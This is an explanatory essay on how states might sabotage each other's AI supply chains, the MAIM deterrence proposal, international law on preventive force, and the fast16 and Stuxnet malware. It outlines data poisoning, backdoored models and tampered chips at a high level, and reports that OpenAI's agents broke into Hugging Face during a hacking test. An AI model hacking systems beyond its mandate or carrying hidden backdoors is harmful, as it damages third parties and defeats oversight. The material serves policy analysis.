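# Cyber sabotage in the AI race: how states might attack data and AI supply chains in peace and war

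## The AI race, what an AI supply chain consists of, and which law applies when

Cyber sabotage is a cyber operation meant to corrupt, degrade or disable something. Espionage, by contrast, copies information without changing the original. Governments now treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of economic and military strength, which gives them a reason to consider sabotaging one another's AI supply chains. An AI supply chain consists of the data, software, models, chips, data centres and power needed to build and run an AI system. A state can attack these in peacetime, mostly by hacking, or in war, when it can also use drones and missiles. Different law applies in each case.

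### The race between the United States and China

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in AI. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). The US government also restricts technology exports to slow China's technological and military rise, according to cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*, a Reuters report in German.

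In a 2017 national plan, China's government set out its own aim of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. It has since emphasised using AI to advance manufacturing, as Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, describes in The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. On the eve of a US-China summit, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported, citing foreign policy analysts, that the US and Chinese governments both see the race as decisive for military, technological and economic advantage.

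People usually argue that a lead of a few months matters because progress compounds. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues in a policy essay that laboratories increasingly use AI to help train the next AI, which will speed up progress. It thinks the US and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the gaps in their export controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has an interest in this argument. The leader also has the newest capabilities to itself for a time. 80,000 Hours calls Anthropic's Claude Mythos the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects China to have one as good about six months later.

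Wang disagrees, at least in part. He accepts that the US leads in models, but he credits China with more electrical power, more researchers and a better coordinated effort to spread AI through the economy. If national power comes mainly from factories and offices that use AI well, a six-month lead in frontier models matters less than Sacks supposed.

Estimates of the American lead depend on who makes them. On 1 May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, the Chinese model scored 90% against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test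 that CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 44% against 78%.

In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported a wider gap by late November, with the best public American model scoring 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and the best Chinese model scoring 47. Part of the widening came from a change in how the index works. A gap of a few per cent and a gap of many months can both be accurate, because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test.

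Computing power is much less evenly divided. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the US since 2022, and about 10% in China. Wang gives the same ratio, roughly seven to one, but 80,000 Hours gives 16 to one, so these estimates are rough.

The lead is so short that a half-year delay could change who is in front, which is why some strategists have begun to write about sabotage as a deterrent. Lawful measures may already cause delays of that size, so sabotage would have to cause longer ones to be worth the risk. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centres. A person with knowledge of the operations of Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, told Reuters that the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months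 to twelve or more if it loses that access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times).

### Copying a model and breaking one

A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data, often on tens of thousands of chips. It produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. If someone steals the weights, the owner loses exclusive control of the model but still has a working model.

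A developer can also copy much of a more capable model's ability without touching the file, by training its own model on the other model's answers. This is called distillation. According to The Business Times, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation. Distillation isn't sabotage, because the copied model still works as well as before, as Claude did after those exchanges. American officials and companies nonetheless often describe it as an attack.

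Espionage includes more than stealing models. A spy may also want a rival's chip orders, research plans or data-filtering methods. Sabotage begins when somebody changes or breaks something. An intruder who can read a file can often alter it too, so a company that finds an intruder in its network may not be able to tell whether the aim was espionage or sabotage.

### One training run, link by link

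A training run starts with data. The developer collects enormous amounts of text, code and images, much of it from the public web, and filters out unwanted material. Later it pays labellers to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. A spy would copy the finished dataset or the labelling instructions, while a saboteur would practise data poisoning, which means deliberately altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves wrongly. This might involve planting pages where the developer's collection software will find them, or corrupting the labellers' work. Because much of the material is public, some of this requires no break-in.

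The next link in the supply chain is software. Training code depends on layers of open-source packages, many written by people the developer has never met, and on drivers from the chip maker. Developers also download other people's models to filter data, generate practice problems or use as a starting point. A saboteur could make a malicious change to a package, or supply a model with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models for anyone to download, and 80,000 Hours notes that these models are popular in the US. A tampered model would therefore spread widely, though the models' popularity is not evidence of tampering.

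The developer then needs chips. A saboteur could alter a chip's design, its built-in software or a shipment on its way to the buyer, so that the chips fail early, compute wrongly or shut down on command. Copying the design would be espionage rather than sabotage, and refusing to sell the chips would be trade policy. China depends heavily on foreign chip suppliers, and Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US. Epoch also estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is perhaps a third of the country's total computing power. Smuggled chips pass through middlemen whom neither the maker nor the final buyer can vouch for, which gives saboteurs a chance to tamper with them.

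The chips have to exchange results constantly during a training run, so developers pack them close together in data centres, whose addresses are public. Researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory have modelled how this concentration affects national power. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* gives their estimates for individual sites, including the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors at Project Rainier in Indiana, which Amazon and Anthropic share. A spy inside such a site would look for the model's weights, while a saboteur would target the machines or the systems that coordinate them. Crashing a run may achieve little, because developers save its state at intervals and can restart from the last good copy. To do lasting harm, a saboteur would have to damage the saved copies or the hardware.

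The leader in the AI race has more to lose at each site. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI ranks as the largest in the world. On those figures, SpaceX would lose as much computing from a one-month outage at Colossus 2 as Huawei would from an outage of about fourteen months at Horinger.

The last part of the supply chain is power and cooling. Rainier draws an estimated 751 megawatts, and the researchers put its cooling water at 458,000 litres. A rack of AI chips draws 30 to 250 kilowatts. Above 100 kilowatts, air cooling is not enough and the rack needs liquid cooling, so a data centre built for older equipment can't simply take over the work. A spy who reads the site's electricity use learns roughly how much computing goes on there. A saboteur would interfere with the controls for the pumps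 and the power supply, or with the grid outside the site. Help Net Security points out that such methods leave less evidence of who acted than a physical strike does. This makes it harder to establish which state, if any, is responsible for an operation, a process called attribution.

For batteries, the United States depends on China. China supplies 59% of US imports of lithium-ion batteries and controls 99% of world production of a key component in the type that data centres favour, according to *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, from the Coalition for Prosperous America. The coalition campaigns for domestic manufacturing, so it has an interest in stressing this dependence. Its figures concern supply and are not evidence of sabotage, but a buyer with few other sources is less free to refuse equipment it distrusts.

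The Maryland and Sandia model is qualitative and does not rank these links by vulnerability. The researchers left poisoned data and compromised chip supplies for later work. Estimating how many months an attack on any one link would delay a rival is still a matter of judgement.

### Integrity and availability

Security engineers sort attacks by what the victim loses. Spies and thieves breach confidentiality. Sabotage harms either integrity, when the system keeps working but gives wrong results, or availability, when it stops. A saboteur could poison data to harm integrity or cause a cooling failure to harm availability, and could use chips or software to do either.

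The victim of an availability attack usually knows within minutes that something is wrong. The loss is roughly the downtime plus the repairs, and a spare site can shorten the downtime. An integrity attack keeps doing harm until someone notices. The developer must then work out which data, saved copies and finished models it can still trust, and may have to repeat a training run that took months.

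The attacker also can't be sure that an integrity attack will work. He often cannot see whether the corruption took hold, and the developer's tests may catch it before anyone uses the model. Some attacks combine corruption with disruption. For example, chips that compute slightly wrongly may spoil a training run until the engineers give up on it. Since large runs suffer plenty of ordinary faults, the engineers may blame bad luck and never ask whether a state was involved, let alone which one.

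### The legal ladder

International law sorts hostile acts between states mainly by what they do to the victim, and much less by the technology involved. From the bottom, the rungs are:

1. Sovereignty and prohibited intervention: each state has authority over its own territory, and other states may not coerce it in matters it has the right to decide for itself.
2. Use of force: Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force, or threaten it, against each other.
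3. Armed attack: this is a grave use of force, and it gives the victim a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter.
4. Law of armed conflict: once a war exists, these rules, also known as international humanitarian law, bind all the parties to it.

The rules on sovereignty, intervention and force determine whether one state may act against another at all, while the top rung, the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties fight and binds aggressor and defender alike. Espionage has no rung of its own because no treaty bans peacetime spying as such, though most countries punish foreign spies under their own criminal law.

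## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the proposal to deter an AI race by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in March 2025 in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, at the time. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

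The paper is partly a forecast and partly advice. The forecast is that a state that fears a rival's AI project will turn to sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. The advice is to settle limits and signals beforehand, so that the threat of sabotage prevents a race without being carried out. Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the paper blurs the two.

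### The argument, premise by premise

The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task. A developer might reach it through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja restated the case six months later in a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), which distinguishes a recursion from the present practice of using AI to help human researchers. If research ran at machine speed, a lead of a few months could turn into an enormous difference in ability.

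The next premise is that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others. That state might develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear weapons no longer protected them. Those rivals could not rely on promises of restraint, so an American promise of peaceful use, for example, would do little to reassure Russia.

Even a state with no wish to dominate anyone could be dangerous. A recursion would run with very little human supervision, and the developer might lose control of the result. Hendrycks and Khoja think this risk would alarm the developer's allies as well as its enemies.

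The last premise is that other states can stop the project. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could protect itself against all this, but only by spending time and money that it needs for the race.

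A government that accepted these premises would expect its rivals to wreck any open bid for superintelligence, so it would hold back. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance at all. When they wrote, China was about six months behind the US and could probably have stolen an American model if it wanted one. They also think nuclear powers could harden their arsenals against an AI-assisted first strike. A defender of MAIM, commenting under their essay, answered that the gap in capability is what matters, and that a recursion could turn a short lead in time into a very large lead in capability. The commenter also counted stealing a model as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows that gap.

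Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses as a ladder. On the lowest rung, a state spies on the rival project to find out how far it has got. It then moves to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and after that to open cyberattacks. The next rung is physical strikes on data centres and their power supply, and the top rung is wider hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis sees two uses for such a ladder in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The target gets repeated chances to back down, and the attacker can find out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a severe one.

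The proposal also includes measures to keep this arrangement stable. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to each other, and say which AI projects they consider dangerous and why. They would build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would let rivals verify where chips are and inspect data centres, perhaps with the help of AI. They would also avoid hardening their projects so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing a bid for dominance. This last measure would be difficult for a company that is also trying to keep out thieves.

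### Prevention instead of retaliation

Under MAD, a state threatens to punish an attack after it happens, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. MAIM is a form of deterrence by denial, in which a state threatens to stop a project before it succeeds and so convinces the other side that the project will fail. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

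Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work. A nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line, and the other side can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough of that side's weapons will survive for it to retaliate, and the retaliation will almost certainly get through. Both sides keep control of their weapons, and both understand all of this. They judge that MAIM lacks a clear red line, visibility, reliable attribution and shared understanding, and they doubt it has the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong test, because a state that means to stop a project does not need weapons that survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage can deter a developer who does not know which rival would carry it out.

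They are right about the surviving weapons. Attribution is harder to set aside, because they also want early, mild sabotage to warn a rival and show that the saboteur is willing to go further. A developer who blames a failed training run on faulty chips receives no warning. To warn the developer, the saboteur has to reveal, at least privately, that the failure was deliberate, which brings back the danger of retaliation.

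*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper in game theory, gives the contrast with nuclear deterrence in a formula. Suppose that a state is considering a nuclear first strike. With probability π the strike works and brings a prize worth V. Otherwise the state suffers a disaster that costs D. Either way, it pays a fixed cost I. The strike breaks even when the prize reaches

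V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

This threshold rises if the disaster is worse or success is less likely. If D is 100 and I is 1, for example, the prize must be worth more than 102 when the chance of success is 50%, and more than 910 when it is 10%.

In the paper's model of an AI race, the cost of a catastrophe, D, has no effect on the threshold. A state that waits does not make a catastrophe less likely, so even a very costly one gives it no reason to wait. MAIM would add a reason to wait, because a state that raced ahead would expect rivals to sabotage it. The strength of that reason depends on whether rivals would really carry out the sabotage.

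### When sabotage pays

A simple inequality shows what a would-be saboteur has to weigh. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and leaves out much that a government would consider. Sabotage pays if

(fall in the chance of rival dominance × loss from dominance) > (chance of identification × cost of retaliation) + cost of the operation.

Suppose the loss from dominance is 100, the chance that the victim identifies the saboteur is 0.5, the harm from retaliation is 12 and the cost of the operation is 1. The right-hand side is then 0.5 × 12 + 1 = 7. Sabotage is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of rival dominance by 0.10, which is a benefit of 10, but not if it cuts that chance by only 0.05, which is a benefit of 5.

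On the upper rungs, the victim of a missile strike will almost certainly know who fired it, so the chance of identification is close to 1. Suppose a rival would otherwise be certain to achieve dominance and the strike would prevent it, a benefit of 100. With the same operating cost, the strike still would not be worthwhile if the harm from retaliation were 99 or more. It is easy to imagine retaliation that harmful between nuclear powers.

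Most objections to MAIM concern one of these terms. If a government can't see how dangerous a project is, it can't estimate the benefit of stopping it. If sabotage delays the project only briefly, the benefit is small. If the victim may respond with force, the harm from retaliation could exceed any benefit.

### Seeing a rival's progress

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the MAIM paper acknowledges. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats this as one of the limits of the nuclear analogy. It challenges strategists' frequent assumption that a great power will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could hide their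 data centres or spread a training run over many of them.

A government might know exactly where a data centre is and still misjudge the work inside. Its electricity use doesn't show whether AI systems have started to design their own successors. MIRI points out that developers themselves can't predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Developers can also improve a model considerably after the main training run. A spy could therefore steal a developer's honest internal forecast and still be misled.

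Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. MIRI considers the appeal to inspections circular, because a state is supposed to obtain them by threatening sabotage, but without them it doesn't know when the threat is justified. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, which MIRI regards as unprecedented and likely to be resisted as blackmail.

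The reply reasonably defends MAIM against the charge that it creates the danger, but it is less useful to a government that has to decide whether to act. That government may attack a harmless project and face the full consequences for no benefit, or it may wait until the dangerous project has finished.

### How much time sabotage buys

MIRI's essay argues that sabotage would delay a project but not prevent it from succeeding. Developers watch training runs closely, so they would probably notice interference long before the end and could return to a saved copy. An attack on hardware would have to reach machines of different makes, run by different organisations, before anyone turned off the power. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Wildeford and Delaney likewise expect developers to rebuild destroyed data centres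 or move their training elsewhere.

Abecassis has also watched people play out such a crisis in two tabletop exercises. The players representing the US and China commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects, and both sides continued development more slowly. He had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and players follow the game designers' assumptions about what sabotage can do.

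In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even effective sabotage would deter a state from pursuing its AI project. In reasoning that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or rivals sabotage it, so it may as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

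Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that insists on racing. If other states tie their threats to the riskiest methods, especially a recursion, the rival has a reason to choose safer ones. The rival must also spend money on protection instead of research. If it hardens its sites, refuses inspections and ignores milder attacks, it reveals its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can build a system with better verification.

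The RAND objection leaves out the difference between stopping voluntarily and being attacked. A government that stops voluntarily keeps its chips and data centres, which it can use for other work, and if the two sides have struck a bargain, its rival stops too. The objection is more persuasive when a government expects no such bargain.

A delay also matters more when the race is close. If the American lead is six to nine months, a delay of that length could let China catch up. But the sabotaged developer would then resume work, and a few months is less than the years that Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind. A saboteur would probably have to strike repeatedly, against engineers who had learned from each attempt. Blocking chip supplies might cause a longer delay, though a state can do some of that lawfully through export controls.

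### Red lines

Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects this process of AIs improving AI to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. Abecassis cites others who think it could finish too quickly for that, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections run from months to years. MIRI is more worried that this red line is as late as one could be drawn, leaving almost no margin for error.

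A developer may also approach Hendrycks's line so gradually that no single step justifies an attack, a problem critics call salami slicing. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs some caution, and rivals know it only because the company chose to publish it. Claude had not crossed the line, because people still supervised the research and it was not fully autonomous. But if the share keeps rising, it's hard to name the month in which a rival should act.

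Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that coding agents' large role in AI engineering today may be an early stage of this process. In 2025, MIRI asked why states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, beyond export controls. The apparent absence of threats and sabotage might mean that governments don't accept MAIM's premises. It might equally mean that they see no emergency yet, or that any sabotage has stayed secret.

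Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American grid. Lawyers routinely work with vague words such as "reasonable". States could begin with a rough understanding and make it more exact as they talk.

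The comparison with the grid is only partly convincing. Everybody would notice a national blackout, so both sides could at least agree that something had happened. There is no such event when a laboratory hands more of its research to AI. Rivals may also have had other reasons for not attacking the grid.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at manufacturing advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, which other states can monitor more easily. But such a line would prevent advanced AI altogether, along with some of its benefits, whereas MAIM would allow projects that rivals considered safe.

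### Escalation and the incident channel

The victim of a maiming attack may retaliate, and fear of retaliation may deter the attack. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear response. The US could also reject MAIM by hardening its AI projects and promising massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination on red lines and escalation ladders.

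Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that if hardening made AI projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain. States would then have to choose between doing nothing and a missile strike. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the US or China going to war over an apparently harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival. But if the rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion, their term for runaway self-improvement, they think a government might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the US did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

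Hendrycks and Khoja again reply that the race is the source of the danger. They argue that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' models, and that a widely understood escalation ladder would give them a less drastic option. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments now regard training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that norm to change as officials grasp the stakes, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But if a state attacked a data centre before the norm changed, other governments would still regard the attack as outrageous.

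Clear communication would matter most in an ambiguous case. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had likely carried it out. Both companies were American. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, officials in Beijing could have spent those days wondering whether the attack was the first step in an escalating campaign of sabotage.

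The US and China have taken a small step towards handling such cases. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The only follow-up with a date in the September accounts was a further exchange, due by November.

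Such a channel would let one government ask the other about an intrusion before responding to it. This is among the easiest of MAIM's stabilising measures to adopt, because neither side has to open its data centres or give up a project. But the government asking could not be sure the answer was true, since a government that had sabotaged a rival could deny it.

### Less threatening alternatives

Several proposals try to reduce the fear behind a preventive attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the US could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them even if it acquired overwhelming AI. Even without complete trust, an adversary that became somewhat more confident of its survival might not go to war. In the inequality, this confidence lowers the loss a rival expects from American dominance. If that loss falls from 100 to 60, the value of the operation falls from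 10 to 6, which is less than the 7 the rival would lose by carrying it out.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, likewise favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. His colleague Mueller has co-written a strategy that would not try to change the pace of AI development. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the US to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to prepare defences against adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. A more resilient ecosystem would make sabotage less rewarding and remove some of the mutual vulnerability on which MAIM depends.

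Others look for an agreement to stop or share control. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive states towards a moratorium on superintelligence. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a forum proposal, would extend MAIM to many states under an international body that controls computing resources. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations. They think the threat of sabotage would push states into such an agreement.

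### Would the upper rungs be lawful?

A missile strike on another country's data centre would fall under the UN Charter's ban on force, and an open cyberattack that destroyed the machines probably would too. The Security Council can authorise force, but the US and China each have a veto, so either would have to claim self-defence to justify attacking the other.

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this literally and hold that a state must wait for the attack to begin. Others accept anticipatory self-defence, which allows a state to use force against an imminent attack. They usually cite the case of the *Caroline*, a steamboat that British forces destroyed in American territory in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must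 be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

On a looser reading, a state may act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself, even if the attack is some way off. The Tallinn Manual, an influential legal experts' guide to the law of cyber operations, favours this reading. It seems to suit MAIM, since a state that waited for a rival to finish its superintelligence might have no defence left, but it still requires that the rival has committed itself to an armed attack. Sabotage based only on fear of what a rival could do one day would be preventive force, which most states regard as unlawful.

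The best-known precedent is Israel's destruction of the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981, before the reactor had begun operating. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that Iraq intended to make nuclear weapons and use them against it. Twelve days later the UN Security Council, including the US, unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter and recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

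A state that bombed an AI data centre would have a weaker legal case than Israel had when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. A reactor can produce material for a known type of weapon, but even an AI developer can't predict what a model will be able to do after training, and most of its uses are civilian. States condemned the 1981 attack, but few protested when Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. An attacker may therefore escape condemnation, but a lack of protest doesn't establish that the attack was lawful.

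Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. On this view, Rehman and colleagues mistake self-defence for aggression when they describe the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". But self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack, and the legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Jensen conclude that building AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent one. A state that trains a powerful model may never decide to attack anyone with it, and a rival can't point to a target or a time. If acquiring a capability were enough, almost any large military programme would give neighbouring states a right to strike first.

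The Charter also forbids threats of force, which is a problem for a system of deterrence. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. If a government published an escalation ladder with missile strikes on data centres near the top, it would reduce the risk of misunderstanding but be more open to legal challenge. It could avoid this problem by leaving the upper rungs vague, but would then lose some of the clarity that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want.

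A treaty would help states legally justify the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. If the US and China agreed to ban recursion, a state that broke the ban would be acting unlawfully, and the other could respond with countermeasures. These are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, that a state takes to make another stop its own unlawful act. They might include some disruptive cyber operations against the banned project, but not bombing it.

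## Fast16 and Stuxnet: software built to sabotage nuclear programmes

Fast16 and Stuxnet are two pieces of software that states apparently wrote in the 2000s to hold back nuclear programmes. They are the closest known precedents for the covert sabotage that MAIM envisages. Stuxnet broke centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while fast16 made engineering programs return wrong answers. Security researchers have studied Stuxnet since 2010 but only worked out what fast16 did in spring 2026.

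### What researchers found in fast16

Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade presented their analysis of fast16 at a conference in Singapore in April 2026, on behalf of the American security company SentinelOne. According to SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the software's core components date from 2005. It spread from computer to computer inside a network, searched for certain programs that do high-precision calculations, and altered their results. Engineers who repeated a calculation on another machine in the same building would probably have got the same wrong answer, because fast16 would have reached that machine too. A check on a separate system would have exposed the error.

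A copy of Fast16 had been in VirusTotal, a public archive of suspicious files, since 2017. Guerrero-Saade found it in 2019, but most specialists took it for a tool that hides spyware. Five leading AI tools later made the same mistake, according to WIRED's *Newly Deciphered Sabotage Malware May Have Targeted Iran's Nuclear Program*.

SentinelOne compared fast16 with old engineering software and found three likely targets: LS-DYNA, an American program for simulating crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese program for modelling water. The company said it had not identified all the targets. In May, *Fast16* (2026), by Symantec, another security company, confirmed LS-DYNA and added AUTODYN, which does similar work. It also found that fast16 interfered only with simulations of the kind used to design nuclear weapons. LS-DYNA is the only program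 on both companies' lists, which The Hacker News gives together in *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026). The journalist Kim Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that there may be one more target, which Symantec could not identify.

The list of targets has political consequences because one of SentinelOne's three candidates is Chinese. *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, praises SentinelOne's technical work but interprets the candidates as evidence of a plan to weaken a country's nuclear engineering, buildings and water management together. Symantec's narrower finding leaves little support for that interpretation. Antiy also considers SentinelOne's publication part of American psychological warfare in the Middle East, though its main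 evidence is the timing.

Symantec found that fast16 could handle up to ten versions of the simulation software. Its developers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers noticed odd results, blamed the new version and went back to the old one, and the saboteurs then adapted fast16 to match. If so, the saboteurs had a continuing source of information about the engineers' work. This is all inferred from the order of the code, but it fits the description of fast16 as a "multi-year sustained operation" by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that worked with Symantec. The Institute's analysis appeared in Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*.

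The researchers also differ on how wrong the results were. SentinelOne described small but systematic errors that might slow research or even lead to catastrophic damage. Symantec found that some changes were large and thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistencies. David Albright, the physicist who founded the Institute, told Zetter that engineers would probably not have found a change of 1% to 5% unusual. He strongly doubts that the false results ever made equipment fail. He thinks it more likely that engineers wasted time and became discouraged trying to fix a design that might have been sound.

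### Who wrote it, and against whom

The main link between fast16 and the United States is a list of file names. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool, which helped NSA hackers avoid clashing with other hackers on the same computer, contained the list. It marked some files as friendly and others as a reason to withdraw. The note beside fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on".

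The entry shows that the NSA knew about fast16 and didn't want its staff to interfere with it. This suggests that the agency or an ally wrote it, but doesn't show which. SentinelOne's report describes the link but doesn't name a government as the author. Zetter thinks the US, Israel or another ally was likely responsible, and *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026) calls it "probably US in origin". The NSA did not respond when WIRED asked about it.

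The evidence that Iran was the target is also circumstantial. Iranian scientists used LS-DYNA in explosives research, and Albright says that publications show both programs were in use in Iran at the time. He thinks the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran, but he does not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. The Institute's headline calls Iran a "credible target". Costin Raiu, a researcher who studied Stuxnet, told WIRED he had "medium-high confidence" in the theory that Iran was the target. Schneier's statement that somebody deployed fast16 against Iran is more certain than this evidence justifies.

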